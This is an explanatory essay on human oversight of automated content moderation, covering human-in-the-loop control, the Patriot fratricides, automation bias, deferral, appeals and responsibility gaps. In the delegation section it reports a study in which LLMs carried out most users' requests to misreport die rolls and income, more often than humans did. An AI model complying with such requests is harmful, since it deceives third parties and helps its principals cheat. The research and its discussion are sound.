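Companies that automate moderation usually promise that people will stay in charge. How much control people have depends on when they can act and what they can still change by then.

The American air defence system Patriot can run in two modes, which John Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode there is a *human in the loop*, and the system will not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode the human is *on the loop*, and the system fires unless an operator stops it.

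Moderation uses both arrangements. When the man's video of the shooting scored 0.88 and was sent to the reviewers' queue, a person was in the loop. If software had removed the video while a moderator watched a list of removals and could cancel them, she would have been on the loop. People can also review a decision after it has taken effect, usually because someone appeals. They can also oversee the system as a whole.

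| Form of oversight | What the person can still change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Whether the action happens at all | The action has to wait for as long as a review takes |
| On the loop | Whether the action continues | She must notice and understand a mistake before it does lasting damage |
| Review after the fact | Whether the effects last, including penalties on the account | Hours to months, though a late correction is worth less |
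| Oversight of the whole system | Future decisions, through the rules, thresholds and training, or by switching the system off | Days to months, since no single case is waiting |

Whether people are in or on the loop matters most when no moderator is available. According to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, posts typically go live within seconds, but flagged posts then wait because platforms have too few moderators. If a person must approve each removal, the shortage leads to more false negatives, because the armed group's propaganda stays up during the wait. If software removes posts and people only check its work, the shortage leads to more false positives, because the witness's video stays down until someone reviews it.

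### Control that means something

An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. In the debate about autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments therefore began to call for *meaningful human control*, without agreeing on what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions that a system has to meet. It adapted them from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own.

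The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. The system must also be disposed to respond correctly if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It classified every new picture correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

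The classifier that removed the Brazilian breast cancer picture failed this condition because it did not respond to the good reason in Facebook's policy for leaving the picture up. Hash matching also fails whenever the reason for posting matters, because a file has the same hash whether a witness or a propagandist posts it. An LLM that reads the policy and the song's lyrics might meet the condition if its verdict reliably changed when the song went from praise to mockery.

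The *tracing* condition requires that we can trace the outcome to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and her own responsibility for its effects. A driver who crashes because she is too drunk to control the car is still responsible, because we can trace the crash to her decision to drink before driving. Similarly, if a platform lowers its threshold to 0.85, we can trace the removal of the man's video to whoever chose that number, provided she had looked at the kind of posts that score between 0.85 and 0.95. If she instead picked the number to fit a budget, without looking at such posts, we can still find the cause of the removal, but the condition is not met because nobody understood what the change would do.

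The two conditions for meaningful human control do not require a person to approve each decision. The relevant reasons can be those of designers, policy-makers or legislators, so a system could act in milliseconds and still be under meaningful human control. A system with a reviewer in the loop could still fail both conditions. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that researchers now broadly agree that mere human control is not enough, given the speed and scale at which these systems operate.

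The conditions are less useful for deciding what a system should do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about whose reasons matter, and that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals. A government censor with an accurate filter and a clear chain of command might satisfy both conditions. They also accept that someone has to decide how reliably a system must respond to those reasons before it counts as tracking them, so in practice control comes in degrees.

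They add that operators have a duty to check, before relying on a system, whether it will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot checks a plane before take-off. Designers should make that check feasible. This duty fits moderation well, but a contractor with 20 seconds per post is in a poor position to refuse the shift, even though she can probably tell that the system doesn't let her do her job properly.

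### The Patriot in 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence report, described by FlightGlobal (2004), found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably lost power. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the operators had 60 seconds to decide.

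The operators had little to check the classification against. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that poor communication links could leave a battery "very much alone" on the battlefield, and that the operators had been trained to trust the software.

Commanders then tried to get a second look before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire. When interference produced a false missile on the radar, the officer directing the batteries told crews to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no missile, so the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

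The officer had real power to prevent the shot but did not realise, in the heat of the moment, what the order would do. That is a failure of tracing in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, even though a human command came directly before the launch. (An army inquiry recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unfair.)

The Defense Science Board nevertheless judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and probably destroyed every one. Including the two friendly planes, nine of its 11 engagements were against enemy missiles, a precision of about 82%. A platform might tolerate that in a spam filter. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during those weeks, over 4,000 for every enemy missile, so even if the system very rarely misclassified aircraft, it was likely to hit a friendly one eventually.

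After the shootings, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can. He thinks people are very bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, and that an automated system run by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he thinks this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console.

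Hawley would keep the automatic mode, because a crew that insisted on approving every shot would be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once. He recommends training operators at length on hard cases and having them build trust in the system gradually, as they learn where it fails. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force oversaw the whole system by requiring batteries to get its permission before firing. This might have been too slow against another ballistic missile, but no more came.

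### What a reviewer can do in 20 seconds

Tania Chatterjee, a doctoral student who interviewed moderators in India, found that employers routinely gave them around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland (2025). The posts came from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. Even with no breaks, this leaves about 19 seconds for each item. Watching one minute of the man's video would take the time available for three posts.

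A reviewer with little time has good reason to agree with whatever the software suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems the system did not flag (errors of omission).

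Recent experiments suggest that the bias is real but often fairly small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of an important cut-off 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure didn't change how often they abandoned correct judgements, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates the danger of bad advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

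*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not how often people miss threats because no alarm sounds.

AI assistance can also make human review faster and more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people checking court filings in cases where the defendant had not responded. With its answers and supporting citations, reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one legal requirement and nearly half as many on two others, and worked 24% to 34% faster.

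The results of human oversight seem to depend partly on how much work it takes to disagree with the system. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort. If a moderator can confirm a removal with one click but has to fill in a form to overrule it, the platform is making automation bias worse.

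Reviewers' expectations also affect how carefully they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which 30% of the drafts under review were defective. The reviewers seem to have been AI models, so the test is only indirect evidence about people. When told that the error rate was 3%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. When told the true rate, they always checked something and let no wrong figure through. Reviewers corrected the mistake whenever they looked up the relevant line. A company that tells its remaining moderators that the new models outperform them may be discouraging them from checking the models' decisions.

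Platforms can also change what reviewers see. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people checking facts with AI help, on questions where the model was unsure of its answer. When people saw the model's verdict, they relied on it too much, which cancelled out the benefit of the help. Showing them only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right, and did not lower it when the model was wrong.

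*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also tested questions on which the model had low confidence. Compared with seeing no suggestion, seeing the model's answer raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. The paper interprets this gap as over-reliance, but the result does not clearly show that wrong suggestions made people less accurate.

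Both studies are relevant to moderation because platforms tend to send people these doubtful cases. The studies suggest showing a reviewer a translation of the song's lyrics and the account's earlier posts, and hiding the score of 0.88 until she has decided. However, no one in these experiments had to judge 1,500 items a day for months, and automation bias could well be stronger in people who do.

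### When a policy promises a human

The policy scholar Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials be free to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies rely on, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms.

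Green made a similar point about companies. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says that the people who review bans of Gmail accounts have many cases and "are on a tight schedule".

Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan through a democratic process. Public approval is hard to apply to private platforms, since Meta's users have no vote on its models, but platforms could easily adopt the first step. For example, a platform could plant known mistakes in its reviewers' queue and publish how many they catch, by language and by rule.

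*Counting the Bandages* warns that testing reviewers with planted errors can overstate how many real ones they would detect. It also mentions the *low-prevalence effect*, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. If this effect applies to reviewers, a better model could make them worse at catching its mistakes, because they would see fewer and stop expecting them.

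### Passing on the doubtful cases

Since people cannot review everything, platforms use *deferral*, in which software decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to people. How doubtful a post has to be depends on the costs. Let m be the cost of leaving up a violating post, w the cost of removing a permitted one, and r the cost of a review. If a post breaks the rules with probability p, the software's expected loss is

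p·m if it leaves the post up, and (1 − p)·w if it removes the post.

If reviewers were always right, the platform should send them a post whenever both of these losses are greater than r. Suppose that m and w are both 1 and r is 0.2. Posts with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 then go to a reviewer. If we treat the man's score of 0.88 as a true probability, the software removes his video, because the expected loss of 0.12 is less than r. But if the loss from wrongly removing a witness's video is 10, the upper limit rises to 0.98 and a reviewer sees it. Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes review less worthwhile and narrows the range.

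The number of reviewers a platform needs depends on how many posts the software passes on to them and how long they spend on each. Suppose users publish a billion posts a day and the software passes on 0.2% of them, or two million. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about 16,700 hours, or 2,800 people reviewing for six hours every day. If the software passes on 2%, the platform needs about 28,000 people, nearly twice as many as the 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2019. It needs the same number if the share stays at 0.2% but each post gets five minutes. A platform with a fixed staff can therefore review more doubtful posts only by spending less time on each.

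The number of doubtful posts also changes from hour to hour. Suppose a team can review 100 posts a minute, and after a shooting the software sends it 110 a minute. If this continues for six hours, 3,600 posts will be waiting and a new arrival will wait 36 minutes, by which time it may have reached most of its audience. For this reason, Facebook researchers Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues treat human review as a queueing problem in *QUEST* (2021).

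*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) accounts for the fact that each post sent to a human reviewer makes other posts wait longer. Its proposed algorithm balances the harm of this delay against the harm of letting the software decide alone. In a crisis, the software may therefore have to decide more of the hard cases by itself. This balance is reasonable for a given number of reviewers, but it is also a reason to keep spare reviewers who speak the languages of places where fighting might break out.

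### Finding the confident mistakes

Deferral catches mistakes only when the software's confidence is low. If a classifier gives a reclaimed slur a score of 0.99, the platform removes the post and no reviewer sees it. In Mazzoni and Failla's test, about 150 mistakes came with high confidence, which suggests that such errors are not rare. Retraining may also fail to correct them. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* notes that people review only the posts that the algorithm selects, so the labels they produce for further training contain little about the posts it misclassified with high confidence.

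To find mistakes among its software's high-confidence decisions, a platform has to check a random sample of them, including decisions to leave posts up. If a share q of these decisions is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no mistake is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q. *Counting the Bandages* uses the same rule to calculate that certifying an error rate below 4.5% takes about 67 checks that find no mistake. Certifying a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

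Such audits take much less staff time than deferral. If software removes five million posts a day with high confidence and the platform audits one in a thousand, auditors would review 5,000 posts a day. Even at five minutes per post, that would take only about 70 auditors.

A sample drawn from all removals can still miss a problem that affects a small group. If 0.1% of the removals are in Amharic, the 5,000 audited posts will include only about five Amharic posts, far fewer than the 67 needed to certify even a 4.5% error rate. The platform should draw a separate sample for each language and each important rule. The auditors shouldn't see the software's score, because automation bias may lead them to repeat its mistakes.

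### Appeals as oversight

An appeal brings in someone who suspects a mistake and has a strong reason to point it out. The man who filmed the soldiers knows where he was standing, which no auditor does. But appeals reveal only the mistakes that people notice and have the energy to contest, and a person harmed by a post that stays up has to rely on reporting it.

The ban that the Oversight Board upheld in June 2026, in its first case about a disabled account, shows how badly both routes can work. Meta had disabled the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers, in 2025. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and a third used a sexual insult against her. The Board found that Meta reviewed these posts together only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, who raised the matter internally twice. Meta removed only the post with the insult after the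 first complaint, then identified the threats and disabled the account after the second.

The Board was seriously concerned that Meta had not reviewed the threats promptly. It noted that anyone without friends at the company would have had no recourse. SMEX concluded that if users need personal contacts to report violations, the reporting system has failed. The first internal review also left the threats up. Human review is not enough if reviewers look at one post when the danger is in another.

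The Board thought the delay also harmed the account's owner, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but these restrictions only stopped it from broadcasting live.

More than 750 public comments on the case met the Board's terms. Many came from people who said that Meta had disabled their accounts without a reason they could understand, and some said it had rejected their appeals within moments. Many believed that no person had been involved at any stage. The Board calls many of these reports anecdotal, and people with a grievance are more likely to comment, so we can't infer from the comments how common such treatment is. But the reports resemble the Al-Shifa case, in which software rejected an appeal because of a classifier's confidence score.

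Because the case was a pilot, the Oversight Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations to Meta. *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* says that platforms should give users detailed reasons for disabling their accounts, including what part automation played in the review. It also says that users should be able to explain their appeals in writing, and that platforms should prioritize human review in edge cases. The full decision adds that an appeal is not effective if it repeats the same automated process with the same inputs.

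These principles support each other. A user who learns that software mistook his satire for a threat knows what to explain, and his explanation gives the reviewer, whether a person or a model, information that was missing the first time. In its paper on automation, the Oversight Board similarly wants users to be able to say that a post was satire, condemnation or an attempt to raise awareness. Appeals should also go to a different reviewer. SMEX points out that in October 2025 the Board recommended that reviewers not handle appeals against their own decisions, and it would make sense to apply this to models as well.

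The principle about edge cases has a weakness, because someone has to pick them out. If a platform picks them using its software's confidence, a mistake the software made with high confidence will be missed on appeal, just as it was in the original decision. For permanent bans, it would be safer to have a person read every appeal that gives a specific reason.

That would be expensive but possible. If 100,000 people a day sent in such appeals and each took ten minutes, a platform would need about 16,700 hours of review a day, as much as for the two million doubtful posts. It could reduce the number of appeals by replacing some permanent bans with temporary suspensions, and a wrongful suspension would end even if nobody read the appeal. The Board noted that Instagram, unlike Facebook, has no temporary suspensions for accounts that break the rules, and suggested that a time-limited suspension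 might sometimes be more proportionate.

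## Who is responsible for an automated decision

Suppose a woman who sells kitchen knives finds nearly all her customers on a social network. In early December the platform's software disables her account for selling weapons. The platform's weapons rule exempts kitchen knives, but the software has misclassified her photographs. She appeals, and a reviewer who has 20 seconds for the case confirms the decision. Three weeks later someone at the company reviews the case again and restores her account, but by then she has missed the Christmas shopping season.

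If she asks who was responsible, she might be asking what caused her loss, among other things. The software, the rule, her photographs and the reviewer's click together caused it. Harm can have a cause without anyone having done wrong, as when a storm causes it.

A seller who loses her account to an automated decision might want to know who is *to blame*, meaning who acted badly and deserves her resentment or even punishment. She might want an *explanation* from someone who has a duty to give one. A manager who joined the company in January could owe her that without being to blame. Or she might want *repair*, such as her account back and money for the lost sales. This doesn't require blame either, since an insurer can pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

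A machine can create one kind of responsibility gap without creating the others. Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes a culpability gap (nobody to blame), an accountability gap (nobody to give a public account) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay). The report adds two gaps that concern the future, one where nobody has a duty to make sure that the machine avoids harm and one where nobody tries to become the sort of person who takes responsibility for it.

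### The argument for a responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which begins with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible because he knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because the man had no control over that.

Matthias then imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. Nothing is broken, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

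1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does in a particular case, or enough foresight of it.
3. The machine itself cannot be to blame.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame for some of the harms that learning machines cause.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) defends the third premise and draws a stricter conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. He argues that its programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. The more the aircraft learns for itself, the less responsible they are for what it does, just as parents are less responsible for their children once they have left home. The officer who sent it out accepted a risk, as she would by firing artillery, but he thinks it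 becomes unfair to blame her once the machine really chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine, he argues, would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but don't understand enough to be responsible themselves. He believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who it was and why. He concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

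His argument concerns machines with something like beliefs and aims of their own. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery, and so, surely, is a classifier that mistakes a chef's knife for a weapon. It is less clear whether the comparison fits an LLM that decides what counts as "praise", but the LLM is still applying the company's policy, however loosely.

Matthias's version covers more cases because it requires only that people can't predict what the machine will do. But his best examples, such as the lift, keep learning while they work. A platform that tests a finished model and releases it unchanged knows much more about that model than the lift's manufacturer knows about the lift.

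### Expected mistakes

The platform couldn't have foreseen that its software would disable this particular woman's account, but that doesn't excuse the platform. Suppose it disables 50,000 accounts a week, and its own audits find that 4% of these decisions are mistakes. Then it chose its threshold expecting to disable about 2,000 accounts wrongly every week. Similarly, a man who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is to blame for hitting someone, even though he couldn't foresee whom he would hit.

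Matthias considers this reply in a footnote and rejects it. He writes that even if we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, this is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help answer the question of responsibility. But the reply works without a guarantee, as long as someone knowingly imposed a risk on other people, because we can then ask whether the risk was reasonable.

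One of Matthias's examples seems to support the reply. A program looks for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted that it would wrongly alarm more healthy people. Matthias thinks we can't justly hold the programmer responsible for the false alarms, since he shifted the errors toward the less dangerous kind and everyone knew the program's limits. That may well be true, but it means that the programmer chose well, not that he had no control.

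So foreseeing errors doesn't make someone guilty. If the platform chose a sensible threshold and corrected its mistakes quickly, perhaps nobody there did anything wrong. It would still have to give the shopkeeper an explanation and restore her account, and arguably pay her some money. Matthias himself points out that society already spreads the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

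### Answering for the machine

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war. But they argue that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for what autonomous robots do, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A platform could similarly name a director who answers for every account its software disables.

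A promise like this can create a duty to explain any harm and repair it, just as a guarantor's promise creates a duty to pay someone else's debt. It is harder to see how it could create blame, because a director who did everything right doesn't become a wrongdoer by signing a form. Sparrow's worry about punishing officers for things they couldn't control applies to her too. The arrangement might still prevent some harm, because a director who has to answer for the system has a good reason to read the test results before signing.

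A company can also be answerable for a decision when no individual can. Danaher summarises Sven Nyholm's suggestion that we treat people who supervise machines like people who supervise other people. A supervisor can be responsible for what a subordinate does without controlling every action. The platform chose the software, set its task, benefits from it and can switch it off. It can also explain the decision and pay compensation after everyone involved has left. Blame suits a company less well, since a company can't feel guilty and a fine may fall on shareholders who knew nothing.

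The philosopher Daniel Tigard, whom Danaher also discusses, thinks there is no responsibility gap. In his view, if we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible; otherwise nobody is a fitting target for blame, and we are wrong to demand one. This seems right about blame, but it would be little help to the shopkeeper if it also ended her search for an explanation.

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* connects the dispute to an older one about how much *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude, matter to responsibility. Responsibility gaps will be fairly common if a responsible party has to be someone we can justifiably resent, but a company can nearly always fill the role if the party only has to answer for the decision and put things right.

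### One account and five people

We need to know more about the people involved to tell whether anyone had control and foresight in the shopkeeper's case, so we will suppose the following facts.

| Person | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writer | The rule exempts kitchen knives | The wording of the rule |
| Labeller | What each training photograph showed, without its caption | The labels on those photographs |
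| Engineer | Tests had shown many mistakes with kitchen knives | The model, but not the launch date |
| Executive | The average error rate, and the engineer's warning about knives | The launch, the threshold and the time allowed for appeals |
| Reviewer | One photograph and a high score | Whether this account stayed disabled |

The policy writer did her job, and the labeller could hardly have guessed that a missing caption would cost a seller her Christmas sales. The engineer knew about the problem and reported it, though he would share the blame if he had hidden the warning in an appendix.

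The reviewer was the only one of the five who saw any of the shopkeeper's case, and she got it wrong. She had real power over the outcome, so she may deserve some blame, but not much if nobody could reliably tell the difference in 20 seconds. The executive is most to blame. She knew that sellers of kitchen knives would lose their accounts, and she could have delayed the launch or given reviewers more time.

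On these facts there is no responsibility gap. Suppose instead that the tests had included no kitchen knives, that this omission wasn't careless, and that the shopkeeper was the first seller affected. Perhaps nobody is to blame then, and Matthias is right about her case. But once the company has restored her account, it knows about the problem. If the software disables another knife seller's account a month later, the executive can't say that nobody could have foreseen it. Meta was in that position when its image bank kept removing the Colombian police cartoon despite successful appeals.

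A company can also create ignorance. Suppose the executive had asked to see only one average error rate, and the engineer's warning never reached her. She wouldn't have known about the knives, but she would have been responsible for not knowing. When the only people in an organisation who can act on a problem don't know about it, the result may look like a responsibility gap, but it is really bad management.

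### Blaming the nearest person

Blame for an automated system's failure sometimes falls on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and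 saved money on testing valves.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. At one point, one pilot was pushing his control forward while another pulled back, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but those on this plane had not yet been replaced. American news reports focused on the pilots.

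American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. This rule assigns responsibility in advance, as Champagne and Tonkens recommend, but it can be unfair to the pilot. Assigning responsibility is fair only if the person also gets enough power to prevent the harm.

A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that came with the car. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking down. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

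Elish doesn't claim that these operators did nothing wrong, and she acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. She also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its operators couldn't tell that it had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had blamed the manufacturer. She expects crumple zones mostly when an accident immediately attracts publicity and the operator could see that something was wrong. Her cases show how crumple zones form, but there are too few of them to show how often.

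The reviewer who confirmed the shopkeeper's ban could easily become a crumple zone, because her name is on the decision and the company can truthfully say that a person checked it. Meta's explanation for the Colombian cartoon also began with a reviewer's mistake. Most reviewers are anonymous, so they are unlikely to be named in the news, but a contractor could still lose her job over such a decision.

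### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher thinks we should sometimes leave responsibility gaps open, though most people who write about them want to close them. His reason is that some decisions are *tragic choices*, in which no option satisfies every moral obligation and even the best one leaves a moral stain. For example, a doctor may be able to save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. She might work out which choice saves more years of healthy life, but the patient she doesn't save still had a claim on her.

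Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. We can persuade ourselves that it isn't really tragic, delegate it to someone else, or make it ourselves and live with the consequences. Delegating to another person has drawbacks too, presumably including the burden it places on that person. A machine can relieve everyone of some of this burden, but only if we don't then insist that a person bear it. He says this is only sometimes an advantage, and that some automated systems make tragic choices harder. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he is more concerned with moral responsibility than with legal liability.

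Moderation does involve such choices. The man's video of soldiers firing on a crowd may be the only evidence of a crime, but it may also show the face of a bystander the soldiers will now look for. A reviewer who leaves it up and later learns that the bystander was arrested might never forgive herself, and sparing her that guilt is a real benefit.

But handing a tragic choice to software can also hide it. Someone at the company still decided, or failed to decide, how to weigh a witness's evidence against a bystander's safety. If the public sees the result as the software's output, nobody will argue about that decision, and the company may come to believe there was nothing to decide. In Danaher's terms, the company would then be coping in the first way while appearing to cope in the second.

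His view is easier to accept if it applies only to guilt. We can spare the reviewer guilt and still require the company to explain how it weighs evidence against safety. Most moderation mistakes also aren't tragic in his sense. When software mistook the shopkeeper's chef's knives for weapons, no two values were in conflict, so nobody needed to be relieved of a burden.

### What delegation does to the person who delegates

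People may behave worse when a machine acts for them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. They could therefore earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. Some of the 597 participants in the first study reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it.

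| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | about 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples, honest or dishonest, to train the machine | about 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same. The researchers explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. People can't avoid noticing what they are doing when they write "if I roll a 1, report a 6", but they can leave the details to the machine when they turn a dial towards profit.

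In later studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or an LLM. About a quarter asked for some dishonesty in the die game, with no clear sign that they asked this of machines more often than of people. In a game about declaring income, where a 35% tax went to the Red Cross, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a person to declare 85.0%.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the four LLMs carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A general reminder about fairness reduced the LLMs' cheating somewhat. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the user's own instructions, worked best, but a company would have to write a new ban for each kind of cheating. The LLMs included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their developers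 have since replaced, so current models may refuse more often.

Unlike someone rolling dice for small sums, a platform executive has colleagues, lawyers and regulators to think about, and automated systems may leave more evidence of what she asked for. The participants also knew exactly what an honest report was, whereas people can disagree in good faith about a moderation threshold. Köbis and colleagues note that their games left out social complications such as collusion.

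Still, the dial resembles how companies often set goals. An executive who tells her engineers to halve the cost of appeals hasn't asked anyone to reject honest shopkeepers' appeals, and might never sign an instruction to do so. This is a reason to require her to approve an expected number of wrongful bans in writing before the system starts.

The refusals also matter for platforms that replace reviewers with LLMs. If a company quietly orders the removal of posts criticising one of its advertisers, some reviewers might refuse or tell a journalist. The experiments give some reason to expect LLMs to refuse less often than people, although none of them involved moderating posts.

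### Whether people want machines to decide

Bigman and Gray ran nine studies of public attitudes for *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In the first, people in the United States and Canada read that either a human driver or a computer program would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, then rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver scored 4.33 on average and the program 2.80, a difference of 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

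Other studies in the series found the same aversion to machines making parole, medical and military decisions, even when the decision turned out well. The aversion seemed to come partly from a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Describing a machine as more capable of feeling didn't reduce the aversion. Stressing the machine's expertise did, but only when its advantage over people was very obvious.

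People seem reluctant in practice too. In another experiment, subjects hesitated to delegate tasks that affected other people to a machine, and impartial observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither trust in the machine nor its perceived usefulness explained the reluctance. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes more recent work by Myers and Everett (2025), who found that people distrust artificial moral advisers that are more utilitarian, or more willing to judge by total consequences, and expect such advisers to be that way. That study was about advice, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bigman and Gray's findings about decisions.

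These results probably apply better to a permanent ban than to a spam filter. Bigman and Gray chose life-and-death dilemmas, and few people would object to software that deletes an advertisement for fake sunglasses. People's aversion to machines making moral decisions also doesn't show that machines decide badly or that a person would decide better.

Bigman and Gray found that people objected less when the machine only advised and a human decided. A platform that wants to reassure its users therefore has a reason to give a reviewer the final decision, even if the reviewer has 20 seconds per case and almost always agrees with the software. The shopkeeper might feel better about her ban if she knew a person had approved it, and she would then probably blame that person.

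## High-impact decisions and the limits set by law

The knife seller lost a season's income because of her ban. Most moderation mistakes, such as removing a joke that a dozen friends would have seen, do much less harm. Lawmakers generally want stricter rules for decisions like the ban, which they call "high-impact", "high-risk" or "significant", but they disagree about how to recognise such decisions.

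### What makes a decision high-impact

*Severity* is how much worse off a wrong decision leaves someone. Losing an account with ten years of family photographs is more severe than losing a comment.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo that loss, which is different from undoing the decision. A platform can easily restore a video announcing a protest, but people who would have come if they had seen it in time will still have missed the protest.

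The *number affected* includes readers as well as authors. If software removes a flood warning, people downstream may lose far more than its author does.

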